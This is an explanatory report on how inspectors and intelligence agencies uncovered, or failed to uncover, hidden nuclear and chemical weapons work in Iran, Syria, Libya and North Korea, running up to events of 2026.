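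The undeclared uranium was a clearer violation. In February 2003 Iran admitted that in 1991 it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. It did so only after the supplier confirmed the sale, following repeated requests from the agency. Iran insisted that it had never tested a centrifuge with this uranium and that its engineers had worked from published sources and computer simulations.

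Inspectors wanted to check this at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. Under its ordinary safeguards agreement, Iran did not have to declare such a workshop, and it argued that it did not have to allow sampling there without an Additional Protocol. In March, Iranian officials kept one building shut, saying it was used for storage and they had no keys. Iran allowed sampling in August. By then workers had removed walls and repainted much of the complex, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran called this an ordinary renovation.

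The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stocks. Iran's story had other problems. According to the IAEA's August report, specialists recognised the Natanz machines as an early European design and judged that nobody could have developed them to that level without testing them with uranium gas. Inspectors had also noticed that 1.9 kilograms of the imported gas was missing. Iran suggested that it had leaked through the valves and evaporated in the summer heat.

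On 21 October 2003, ten days before the IAEA board's deadline, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002. According to the IAEA's November report, Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. Iranian officials had also told inspectors that they had scrapped the Kalaye machines, but then brought them out from another location in Tehran.

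The particles helped to force this admission, but most of the highly enriched ones probably did not come from the tests. Iran said that its tests had enriched uranium only to 1.2 per cent and that the highly enriched particles had come in on imported parts. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistani equipment, and the results mostly supported Iran's explanation. Diplomatic pressure may have done as much to bring about the admission, which came on the day Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment.

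### Fordow

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, American officials said Iran had disclosed the plant because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. The three governments had been planning to reveal the plant early in any talks with Iran, and they gave the IAEA more detailed information after Iran's letter.

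It is less clear how long the United States had known about the plant near Qom. In *Remarks by Department Spokesperson Ian Kelley on Iranian Nuclear Facility (Excerpts)* (2009), the State Department's spokesman said the United States had watched the site for several years. But IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) reports that officials first saw construction consistent with enrichment only in early 2009. A classified American estimate from 2007 apparently contained no evidence of a second plant. Both accounts could be true, since analysts can watch a tunnel for years without knowing what it is for.

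The start date also mattered legally. Iran had stopped applying the early-notice rule in March 2007, and said it had started building the plant in the second half of that year. The IAEA replied that the rule still applied, so Iran had broken it even by Iran's own dates. If the design work began in 2006, as some governments told the agency, Iran broke the rule while still accepting it.

Satellite images could not settle this. They showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), an American research group, found renewed activity in an image from June 2007, but thought Iran might have dug the earlier tunnels for another purpose.

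Inspectors visited in October 2009 and found a nearly finished building with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, though none were installed. Its layout matched the intelligence they had received. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. That would explain putting the plant inside a mountain, and perhaps the secrecy too, but Iran was still required to tell the IAEA. American officials argued that the plant was too small to supply power stations and about the right size for a weapons programme.

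### Al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian province of Deir Ezzor. The following April, American officials published photographs taken inside it and said it was a reactor that Syria had been building since 2001 with North Korean help. By 2005 the Americans had heard that the two countries had a joint project in the area, but they could not tell what the building was.

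The IAEA received this evidence only after the building had been destroyed. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new structure. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. IAEA (2010) also examined Syria's efforts to buy pumps, graphite and barite. Graphite can slow the neutrons in a reactor, and barite makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said these efforts were unrelated to nuclear work, but its explanation for the barite did not fit the agency's other information.

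Syria then stopped cooperating on the site. In 2011 the IAEA's new head, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (UN News, *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011).

The case might have ended there if Bashar al-Assad's government had not fallen in December 2024. Inspectors sampled three places linked to the reactor that year, and the samples revealed more processed uranium at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, visited in August and said inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

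About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal lay behind the walls, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). Excavation at al-Kibar had also uncovered a cooling system suitable for a reactor. The agency now confirmed that Syria had failed to report the reactor, the store, and a plant that made the reactor's fuel. Grossi said the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

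So the IAEA had reached the right conclusion in 2011 from samples, purchase records and other governments' intelligence. But the fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the bombing, and inspectors found it because Syria told them where it was.

### Libya and the Khan network

The early European design at Natanz had come through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge plans home from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan led Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold its technology abroad through a network of engineers and businessmen. Iran told the IAEA that it had received centrifuge drawings from a foreign intermediary around 1987 and had imported about 2,000 parts by 1997.

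Libya revived its nuclear programme in 1995. It bought 20 complete centrifuges from the network, then ordered enough parts for 10,000 of a more advanced type. The IAEA was inspecting a Libyan research reactor throughout this period but did not find out.

British and American intelligence uncovered Libya's nuclear programme by getting inside A. Q. Khan's supply network. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, cited by Lewis, American intelligence recruited one member, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. In October 2003 the two governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya. It was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its programme, and inspectors arrived before the end of the month.

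Libyan officials had approached Britain in March, hoping to end their country's isolation, so the seizure probably did not start this process. But the seizure made it much harder for them to hide part of the programme while giving up the rest.

The Additional Protocol might not have done much to reveal the purchases. Its trade reports come from governments, and Khan's suppliers deceived governments about their shipments by using middlemen and false descriptions. But the middlemen also gave intelligence agencies more people to recruit.

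### Does it matter who finds a site first?

Intelligence agencies had the first known leads in all four cases. The IAEA came closest to finding something on its own at Kalaye, where it proved that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium, but it started from published reports about the workshop. Judging by these cases, the reforms gave inspectors better ways to investigate leads but did not make them much better at finding them.

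Defenders of the IAEA reply that finding a site is only part of the job. An intelligence agency may know about a plant but be unable to prove it without revealing its sources, and other governments may suspect its motives. Inspectors can take samples, question engineers and compare the answers with shipping records. They can also rule out suspicions. In October 2003 they checked press reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in western Tehran, saw no sign of it, and took samples to be sure. But inspectors can confirm only what a state lets them see. They could not settle the Syrian case until the government changed, and since June 2025 they have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium.

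Safeguards also stop a state from simply using its declared material. Iran got around this on a small scale by using about seven kilograms of uranium oxide in secret experiments, processing some of it to extract plutonium, and years later reporting the material as lost in processing. An accountant might overlook a few kilograms, but a reactor like Syria's needed tonnes of fuel, so Syria had to set up a hidden fuel plant and store as well.

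This makes cheating harder. A state has to build more sites, trust smugglers and perhaps put its plant inside a mountain, and each step gives outsiders another chance to notice. The argument is persuasive but hard to test, because a government that decides not to start a secret programme leaves little evidence of why.

The four cases are even weaker evidence about the Additional Protocol, because none of these states had it in force while they were hiding the work. Iran applied it voluntarily from the end of 2003 until February 2006, and construction at Fordow resumed shortly before Iran stopped applying it or later that year. The inspections may have held Iran back, but Iran was also openly restarting enrichment at the time.

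South Korea offers better evidence. It brought the Protocol into force in February 2004, and that August it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers four years earlier. But this was only a laboratory experiment, and a government determined to hide something larger could have refused to sign.

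## How did North Korea build an enrichment plant unseen?

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took three visitors from Stanford University to a building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and showed them about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Foreign analysts had watched the complex by satellite for years, and inspectors had worked there until April 2009, but nobody outside North Korea had publicly identified the plant.

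### What the visitors saw

The visitors were Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, and his colleagues John Lewis and Robert Carlin. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker recalls climbing the steps to a modern control room on the second floor. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges, but through the windows he saw two halls, each about 50 metres long, with three lines of paired machines running the full length.

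A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

The chief process engineer said that the plant had six cascades and was already making reactor fuel. He said that its capacity was 8,000 separative work units (a measure of isotope separation) a year, which is four per centrifuge, and that the rotors contained iron. That output and the iron suggested the P2, a Pakistani design with steel rotors. The P2 enriches uranium more than twice as fast as the P1, the model that Iran mainly used at Natanz, according to Crail's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*.

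Hecker could not verify that the machines were running, but he thought the plant was either working or soon would be. His hosts answered as few questions as they could and hurried the group past the control room screens. When he said that other countries would worry about bomb material, a senior official replied that anyone could tell from those screens that the cascades were set up for reactor fuel. Hecker also could not check that North Korea had made the centrifuges itself, or that it could produce uranium hexafluoride, the gas they run on.

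### Fuel or bombs

The same 8,000 units can yield very different amounts of uranium. The result depends on how far the operators enrich it and how much uranium-235 they leave in the waste, which the engineer put at 0.27 per cent. The standard formula for the work needed is:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Making a kilogram of 3.5 per cent reactor fuel from natural uranium takes about 4.6 units, and making a kilogram of 90 per cent bomb material takes about 200. The plant could therefore make roughly 1.7 tonnes of fuel or 40 kilograms of bomb material a year. Hecker estimated up to two tonnes of fuel or up to 40 kilograms of bomb material, which he considered enough for one or two bombs.

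The fuel figure suited a small power reactor that North Korea was building nearby, which needed four tonnes for a full load. But most of the work of making bomb material comes early, when the centrifuges process large amounts of barely enriched uranium. *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) found that nearly 70 per cent of the centrifuges in a Pakistani plan for a bomb plant only took the uranium to 3.5 per cent. A hidden plant with 1,000 centrifuges could enrich the uranium from Yongbyon's 2,000 to weapon grade, and together the two plants could make about 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. The reactor gave North Korea a civilian reason to do most of this work in the open.

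### A converted workshop

Iraq buried its power lines to hide how much electricity its calutrons would use. Centrifuges need far less power and little space. The Yongbyon building was about 120 metres by 18, less than a third of the area of a football pitch. In slides for a talk later that month, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), Hecker warned that North Korea could build a copy of the plant anywhere and that outsiders would struggle to detect it.

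North Korea built the plant inside an existing workshop, which it gutted. The workshop had made fuel rods for its plutonium reactor. North Korea had disabled it under a 2007 agreement, and Hecker had walked through it in February 2008 to check. An American technical team and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon until mid-April 2009, when North Korea expelled them after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch. Hecker's hosts said they began building the enrichment plant in April 2009 and finished it about 19 months later, a few days before he arrived.

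The centrifuge builders could do most of their work indoors, in a fuel workshop. Satellite images showed a new blue roof along the whole building, but that had plenty of innocent explanations. Analysts did spot the power reactor at the same complex, because its builders had dug a pit roughly 40 metres by 50.

### Where the centrifuges came from

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2010, Hecker (2010) argued that North Korea had probably built and tested at least some of the cascades at an undisclosed site, then copied them at Yongbyon. He did not believe that it had started from nothing in April 2009, because Iran had taken about 20 years to buy, build and run cascades on this scale, and its plant at Natanz still had less than half the capacity that North Korea claimed for Yongbyon. At a briefing a few weeks earlier, Crail reports, Hecker had gone further, saying that the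 centrifuges must have stood in another plant first. The December claim is easier to defend, because although North Korea needed somewhere to make parts and practise running cascades, that place could have been much smaller than the hall at Yongbyon.

Physical evidence also pointed to earlier work. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States samples of aluminium tubes and copies of production records as a goodwill gesture, and both carried traces of highly enriched uranium. The traces are fairly weak evidence that North Korea had enriched uranium itself, since Pakistani parts had probably carried similar particles into Iran.

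The other was a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network shipped to Libya in 2001. The IAEA concluded that it "very likely" came from North Korea, according to *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011). If so, North Korea could make the gas by 2001, when IAEA inspectors were stationed at Yongbyon to monitor its frozen plutonium plants. North Korea first admitted this in 2010, to Hecker.

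### What outsiders already knew

Hecker thinks North Korea began working on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up in the 1990s with Khan's help. Lewis and Lair write in *A new enrichment plant at Yongbyon* that Khan supplied P2 centrifuges in exchange for Nodong missiles. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Khan delivered about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Khan's laboratory also trained North Korean specialists. In late 2001 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had tried to buy large quantities of centrifuge materials.

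In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, reportedly admitted it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*. North Korea then denied both the programme and the admission.

The dispute ended the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium plants in return for a promise of two power reactors. The inspectors left at the end of 2002. North Korea then extracted plutonium from fuel stored under the deal and used it in a nuclear test. The Americans were right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, but the confrontation ended outside monitoring of the plutonium programme, which was closer to producing a bomb.

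They were also unsure how far the enrichment had progressed. In December 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea could make enough uranium for two bombs a year from the middle of the decade, but by 2007 it had downgraded that assessment. Hecker expected to find only research. American intelligence had been wrong about a secret North Korean site before, at Kumchang-ri, where inspectors found empty tunnels.

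North Korea's own announcements convinced few people. In April 2009 it said it would build a power reactor and make the fuel for it. That September it told the Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded and was entering the "completion phase". In November 2010, one of Hecker's hosts reminded him that "no one believed us, including you". Five weeks earlier, on 8 October, Albright and Brannan had published a review of the evidence, which UPI (2010) reported the same day. They concluded that North Korea could probably build at least a pilot plant, but found no sign that it had bought the materials for 3,000 centrifuges. They could not say where such a plant might be, and a Western intelligence official had told Albright that there were thousands of possible sites.

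Outsiders had therefore had specific evidence of the programme for at least nine years, but did not know its size or location. Arms Control Wonk (2010) wrote that experts had disagreed since 2002 "only over the scale of the cheating". These gaps mattered because negotiators would bargain differently over a laboratory than over a plant that could make a bomb every year, and inspectors need a location before they can ask to visit. Even after outsiders saw the plant at Yongbyon, they did not know whether there was a second. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that by the end of 2014 North Korea had about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium if Yongbyon was its only production plant, and 240 kilograms if there was another.

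North Korea's legal duty to declare the plant is less clear than Iraq's was. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and treaty members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal took legal effect. But in 1992 it had promised South Korea not to enrich uranium, and from 2006 the Security Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear programme and follow the treaty's safeguards rules. The IAEA still treats the plant as undeclared.

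### Why North Korea showed the plant

Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, learned of the plant when he visited Yongbyon in early November 2010. Foreign Ministry officials seemed surprised that anyone had told him. He told them that nobody would believe the plant was peaceful unless they let in international inspectors, or at least Hecker. Hecker had been asking to see North Korea's enrichment work since January. The chief process engineer told Hecker that the staff had not wanted to show him the plant, but their superiors had ordered them to.

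In his November slides, Hecker wrote "We really don't know" about why North Korea revealed the plant, then suggested several possible motives. The power reactor would soon be obvious from above, and its need for enriched fuel gave North Korea a civilian explanation for admitting to enrichment. North Korea may also have wanted to show that it was not about to collapse, or to hint that it had a second route to the bomb. Nikitin (2011), in a report for the US Congress, writes that some observers saw an attempt to draw other governments back to negotiations, while others saw determination to press on despite sanctions. North Korea could have had all of these motives at once.

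Hecker thought the plant was probably for reactor fuel, partly because its blue roof did nothing to hide it. That looks less likely now. At the stated capacity, the plant could have enriched enough uranium for the reactor's first load of fuel in about two years. But the IAEA saw no sign of the reactor starting up until October 2023, and by then North Korea had expanded the plant twice. By the end of 2020, the plant could have made about 540 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021).

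### Kangson

In 2010, Hecker worried most that North Korea had another plant, at least as large, set up to make bomb material. In May 2018, Albright publicly named Kangsong (now usually spelled Kangson), a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang. He had been discussing it with governments for several months, as he explains in *Revisiting Kangsong* (2018). Lewis and Lair credit researchers at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, with first identifying the building in public.

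The IAEA was more cautious. Its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), published that August, said only that the complex "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. Less than three weeks later, North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, touring a plant for weapon-grade material. More photographs followed in January 2025. Lewis and Lair matched the first set to Kangson and the second to Yongbyon, then used them to estimate how many centrifuges each hall held:

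| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | Weapons uranium per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kangson** | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 73 kg |
| **Yongbyon, first hall** | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| **Yongbyon, second hall** | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 kg |
| **Yongbyon annex** | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| **Kangson annex** | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 kg |

Their total for the first Yongbyon hall is very close to the figure the engineer gave Hecker, although they count twelve cascades where he counted six.

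If the Kangson plant was running soon after 2003, North Korea already had twice as many centrifuges as Hecker saw, and the CIA's 2002 estimate of two bombs a year was closer to the truth than its later, lower assessment. An early start would also explain how North Korea could fill a hall at Yongbyon so quickly. But a satellite image from 2002 shows only that the building was under construction. North Korea could have finished it and then taken years to install the centrifuges.

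### The plants that North Korea now advertises

North Korea started another building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024, and this time outsiders noticed early. Analysts at Beyond Parallel, a project of an American think tank, have used satellite images to trace the work from its first month. In June 2025, when the shell was only just finished, the IAEA said that the building resembled Kangson. North Korea had reused a layout, as Iraq had for its second calutron plant, and this made the new building easier to recognise.

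North Korea does not seem to have minded exposure. In June 2026 state media showed Kim walking between rows of centrifuges at a new plant (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). Kim said that the country's capacity to produce weapons material had "more than doubled" in five years. Lewis and Lair's count roughly supports this, with 52 cascades in 2021 and 24 added since then in the two annexes. In August the IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that the new building could hold up to 28 more on two floors, which would bring the total to 104. The agency also saw signs that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January (The Star, *New nuclear facilities emerge*, 2026).

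Even with photographs, estimates of total capacity differ. VERTIC, a research group in London, puts it at 90,900 units a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is more than eleven times the capacity Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. Lewis and Lair's figures, with 28 cascades in the new building, add up to about 68,000 units. North Korea says the new plant uses more sophisticated technology. That might account for some of the difference, but nobody outside the country can test the machines.

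On 18 November 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that North Korea had been extending the original Yongbyon plant again since mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October (ABC News, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). The private news service NK Pro had already reported the work in September (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).

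North Korea may have other enrichment plants that it has not shown in photographs. Grossi has named Yongbyon and Kangson in his statements this year, while The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a third suspected site at Kusong. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that four enrichment facilities were running every day, though he may have been counting buildings rather than sites. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009, when work reportedly began on the hall Hecker saw.

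## What did Syria leave out of its 2013 chemical weapons declaration?

In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from its weapons programme and gave them up for destruction. It kept other parts of the programme hidden, including bombs and rockets designed to carry nerve agent. Inspectors from the OPCW, the body that verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, found gaps in the declaration within about a year. They did not recover the hidden munitions until May 2026, 17 months after rebels overthrew the government.

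### The 2013 agreement

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 1,400, though other estimates are lower. Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. But the United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and Russia, Assad's ally, joined Washington in pressing Syria to give up its chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*.

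Syria joined the convention on 14 September. On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council both set out terms for eliminating the programme. The convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, and Syria then had 30 days to submit its declaration.

Assad therefore had to declare enough to satisfy Washington and Moscow, but may have hoped to keep something back. His declaration was substantial and included the nerve agents sarin and VX, as well as sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. According to Newsday, Syria said in 2013 that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations.

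This part of the agreement mostly worked. Kimball reports that the international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. The number of facilities is higher than the number of locations, but one location can hold several facilities.

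The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared, as al-bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, points out. Some people on social media took the certification to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Kimball calls the declared weapons the "vast majority" of the arsenal, which may be right, but nobody can calculate the share without knowing how much Syria hid.

### The Declaration Assessment Team

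In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria had declared everything. The team compared the declaration with Syrian documents, interviews with officials and test results for samples from declared sites. When it found discrepancies, it asked Syria to explain them, and Syria often responded by changing its declaration.

Syria had amended the declaration 17 times by September 2021, and 20 issues were still open, according to al-bab (2021). It had made 20 amendments by October 2024, two months before Assad fell. The OPCW says it has raised 26 issues since 2014, of which Syria had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

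Some of the early omissions may have been honest mistakes, according to al-bab. Syria was in a civil war and had little time to list a programme spread over dozens of buildings. But its explanations did not improve with time, and in 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained that many of its answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible".

In 2021 the OPCW reported that samples from large storage containers at a site Syria had declared contained an undeclared chemical warfare agent. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that this could mean Syria had continued undeclared production, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors Find New CW Agent in Syria*. The agent could also have been left over from before 2013. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong about the containers, but not how much agent they had once held or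 where it had gone.

Syria also left questions from the OPCW unanswered. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility and that was the subject of one of the open issues. It said the same strikes had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence in a separate investigation of a suspected chlorine attack. The OPCW wrote three times to ask about the damage but had received no reply by September.

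In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any country. A member demanding a challenge inspection would have had to name a place, and contradictions in Syria's paperwork did not necessarily point to one.

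### Hexamine

The strongest evidence that Syria still had undeclared weapons came from their use. Sarin breaks down in the environment but leaves traces, which can include substances that its makers added or failed to remove. Investigators can compare these traces with what they know about how a government makes sarin.

One such substance is hexamine. A joint UN and OPCW body and the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team both identified it as a stabiliser in the Syrian government's sarin, according to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documents abuses in the war. Their finding linked the government to the 2013 attack on Ghouta and to attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in Hama province.

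The attack on Ghouta happened before Syria joined the convention, so the hexamine found there is evidence about who carried out the attack but not about what Syria later hid. The Ltamenah attacks came more than two years after the last of the declared chemicals had left the country. If the sarin used there was the government's, then the government had either kept some of its old stock or made more, without declaring it. Either would have broken the convention.

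Hexamine alone could not prove this. It has ordinary uses, such as solid fuel for camping stoves, and in principle someone else could have copied the government's recipe or stolen some of its sarin. The investigators had to combine the chemistry with other evidence, such as weapon fragments, witness accounts and aircraft movements. The Investigation and Identification Team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, which is usual for international fact-finding but lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

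According to Abdulghany, the team has attributed six attacks to Assad's forces and a seventh, at Marea in 2015, to Islamic State. Arab News reports that the agent used at Marea was sulfur mustard, which Syria had also declared. So finding an agent that the government once possessed was not enough to show that the government had used it.

Some of the attacks are also weak evidence of hidden stocks. Investigators have repeatedly accused Assad's forces of dropping chlorine, which the convention lets members keep for peaceful purposes because it has many civilian uses, including water treatment. Unlike sarin, the chlorine for an attack can come from a waterworks.

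The hexamine evidence made it much more likely that Syria was hiding sarin or the means to make it, but it could not show inspectors where.

### Syria's and Russia's objections

Assad's government repeatedly denied having any chemical weapons left, and denied using them. But it amended its declaration 20 times to admit to things it had left out, which casts doubt on the first denial.

Russia mainly objected that the OPCW was keeping the case open for political reasons. Its representative repeated this at the Security Council on 3 September 2026, saying that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria (transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). The representative said Syria's declaration could have been settled much earlier if the inspectors had acted in good faith.

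The OPCW has answered that it could not settle a declaration full of "gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies". It has also reminded its members that under the convention, the state that has the weapons must declare them, not the inspectors. After the discoveries of May 2026, Fernando Arias, then its director-general, said they confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

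In June, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to "assign blame" for the finds, and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself" (United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In a letter to the OPCW, Russia also predicted that British experts would reach the sites first, destroy evidence that Western companies had supplied Assad's programme, and fabricate evidence that Russia had covered up chemical attacks. The long passages of the letter quoted in al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) contain accusations but no evidence.

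It is now hard to argue that the OPCW kept the case open for no good reason. Syria's new government has an interest in discrediting the old one, and its officials helped find the weapons, so it was reasonable to ask for careful checks. But the OPCW's doubts began about ten years before that government took power, and they rested on samples and on contradictions in Assad's own statements. OPCW inspectors were also at the sites in May, and in August they checked the recovered munitions against Syria's new declaration.

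By September, Russia was praising Syria's cooperation and had welcomed the decision to restore Syria's rights in the OPCW. Russia still blamed the inspectors for the delay.

### Access after Assad

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Israel immediately bombed Syrian weapons sites, including some linked to chemical weapons. Its foreign minister said this was to keep the weapons away from "radicals". The strikes may have destroyed undeclared weapons and the evidence that they existed.

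In February 2025, Arias met Syria's new leaders in Damascus and called the visit "a reset" after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). In March and April, inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that these included parts of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which outsiders had long believed was central to the programme. In June, the OPCW handed the Declaration Assessment Team's work to a new Office of Special Missions, and from October it had staff in Damascus continuously.

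The new government was willing to help, but it told the OPCW that it did not know enough to say which parts of the programme Assad had left out of the declaration. Most of the people who did know had worked for his government, which no longer existed. In Iraq in 1991, by contrast, officials knew where the calutrons were and only had to be made to talk.

The inspectors therefore began by interviewing former weapons experts. These interviews supported their view that Syria had not declared the whole programme, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The OPCW also had information about more than 100 further locations that might have been linked to chemical weapons, about four times as many as Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought at least four of them might be sites Syria should have declared.

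Syria handed over 34 sealed cartons of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. By June its UN ambassador put the total at more than 60,000 pages. In October Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, said that the government had submitted around 100,000 documents. According to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), they cover how the programme made, stored and moved its agents, and who gave orders to use them. Sheikhani also said that Assad's government had set up shell companies abroad to import ingredients. A. Q. Khan's suppliers had similarly used middlemen to disguise centrifuge parts.

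Samples produced results before the main search did. In September 2025 Nakamitsu told the Security Council that laboratories had found evidence of nerve agents in samples from one site (United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*). Inspectors also sampled decaying, buried barrels. The first samples, from August 2025, contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Inspectors took four more samples in January 2026 and found a second agent.

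But weapons could still go missing even when inspectors had access. Syria reported in early 2026 that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and its army opened an investigation. The OPCW has not said what was in them.

The security situation caused further delays. UK officials told the Security Council in September 2025 that Israeli military action had delayed OPCW visits (UK government, 2025). OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and resumed visits only when the region was calmer.

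### The finds of May 2026

At the beginning of May, an OPCW team and Syrian officials went to several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. They found bombs, rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW reported "dozens" of munitions on 26 May. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, put the number at more than 70, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. He said searches at three locations had also turned up ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons, and hexamine. Syria had arrested 18 people in connection with the programme, including several former major generals.

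The bombs were the same type as those used at Ltamenah and at Khan Shaykhun, another town that Assad's forces attacked with sarin in 2017. The rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. Investigators could now compare fragments from the attacks with whole munitions from the government's hidden stores, and the matches support the earlier findings about who carried out the attacks.

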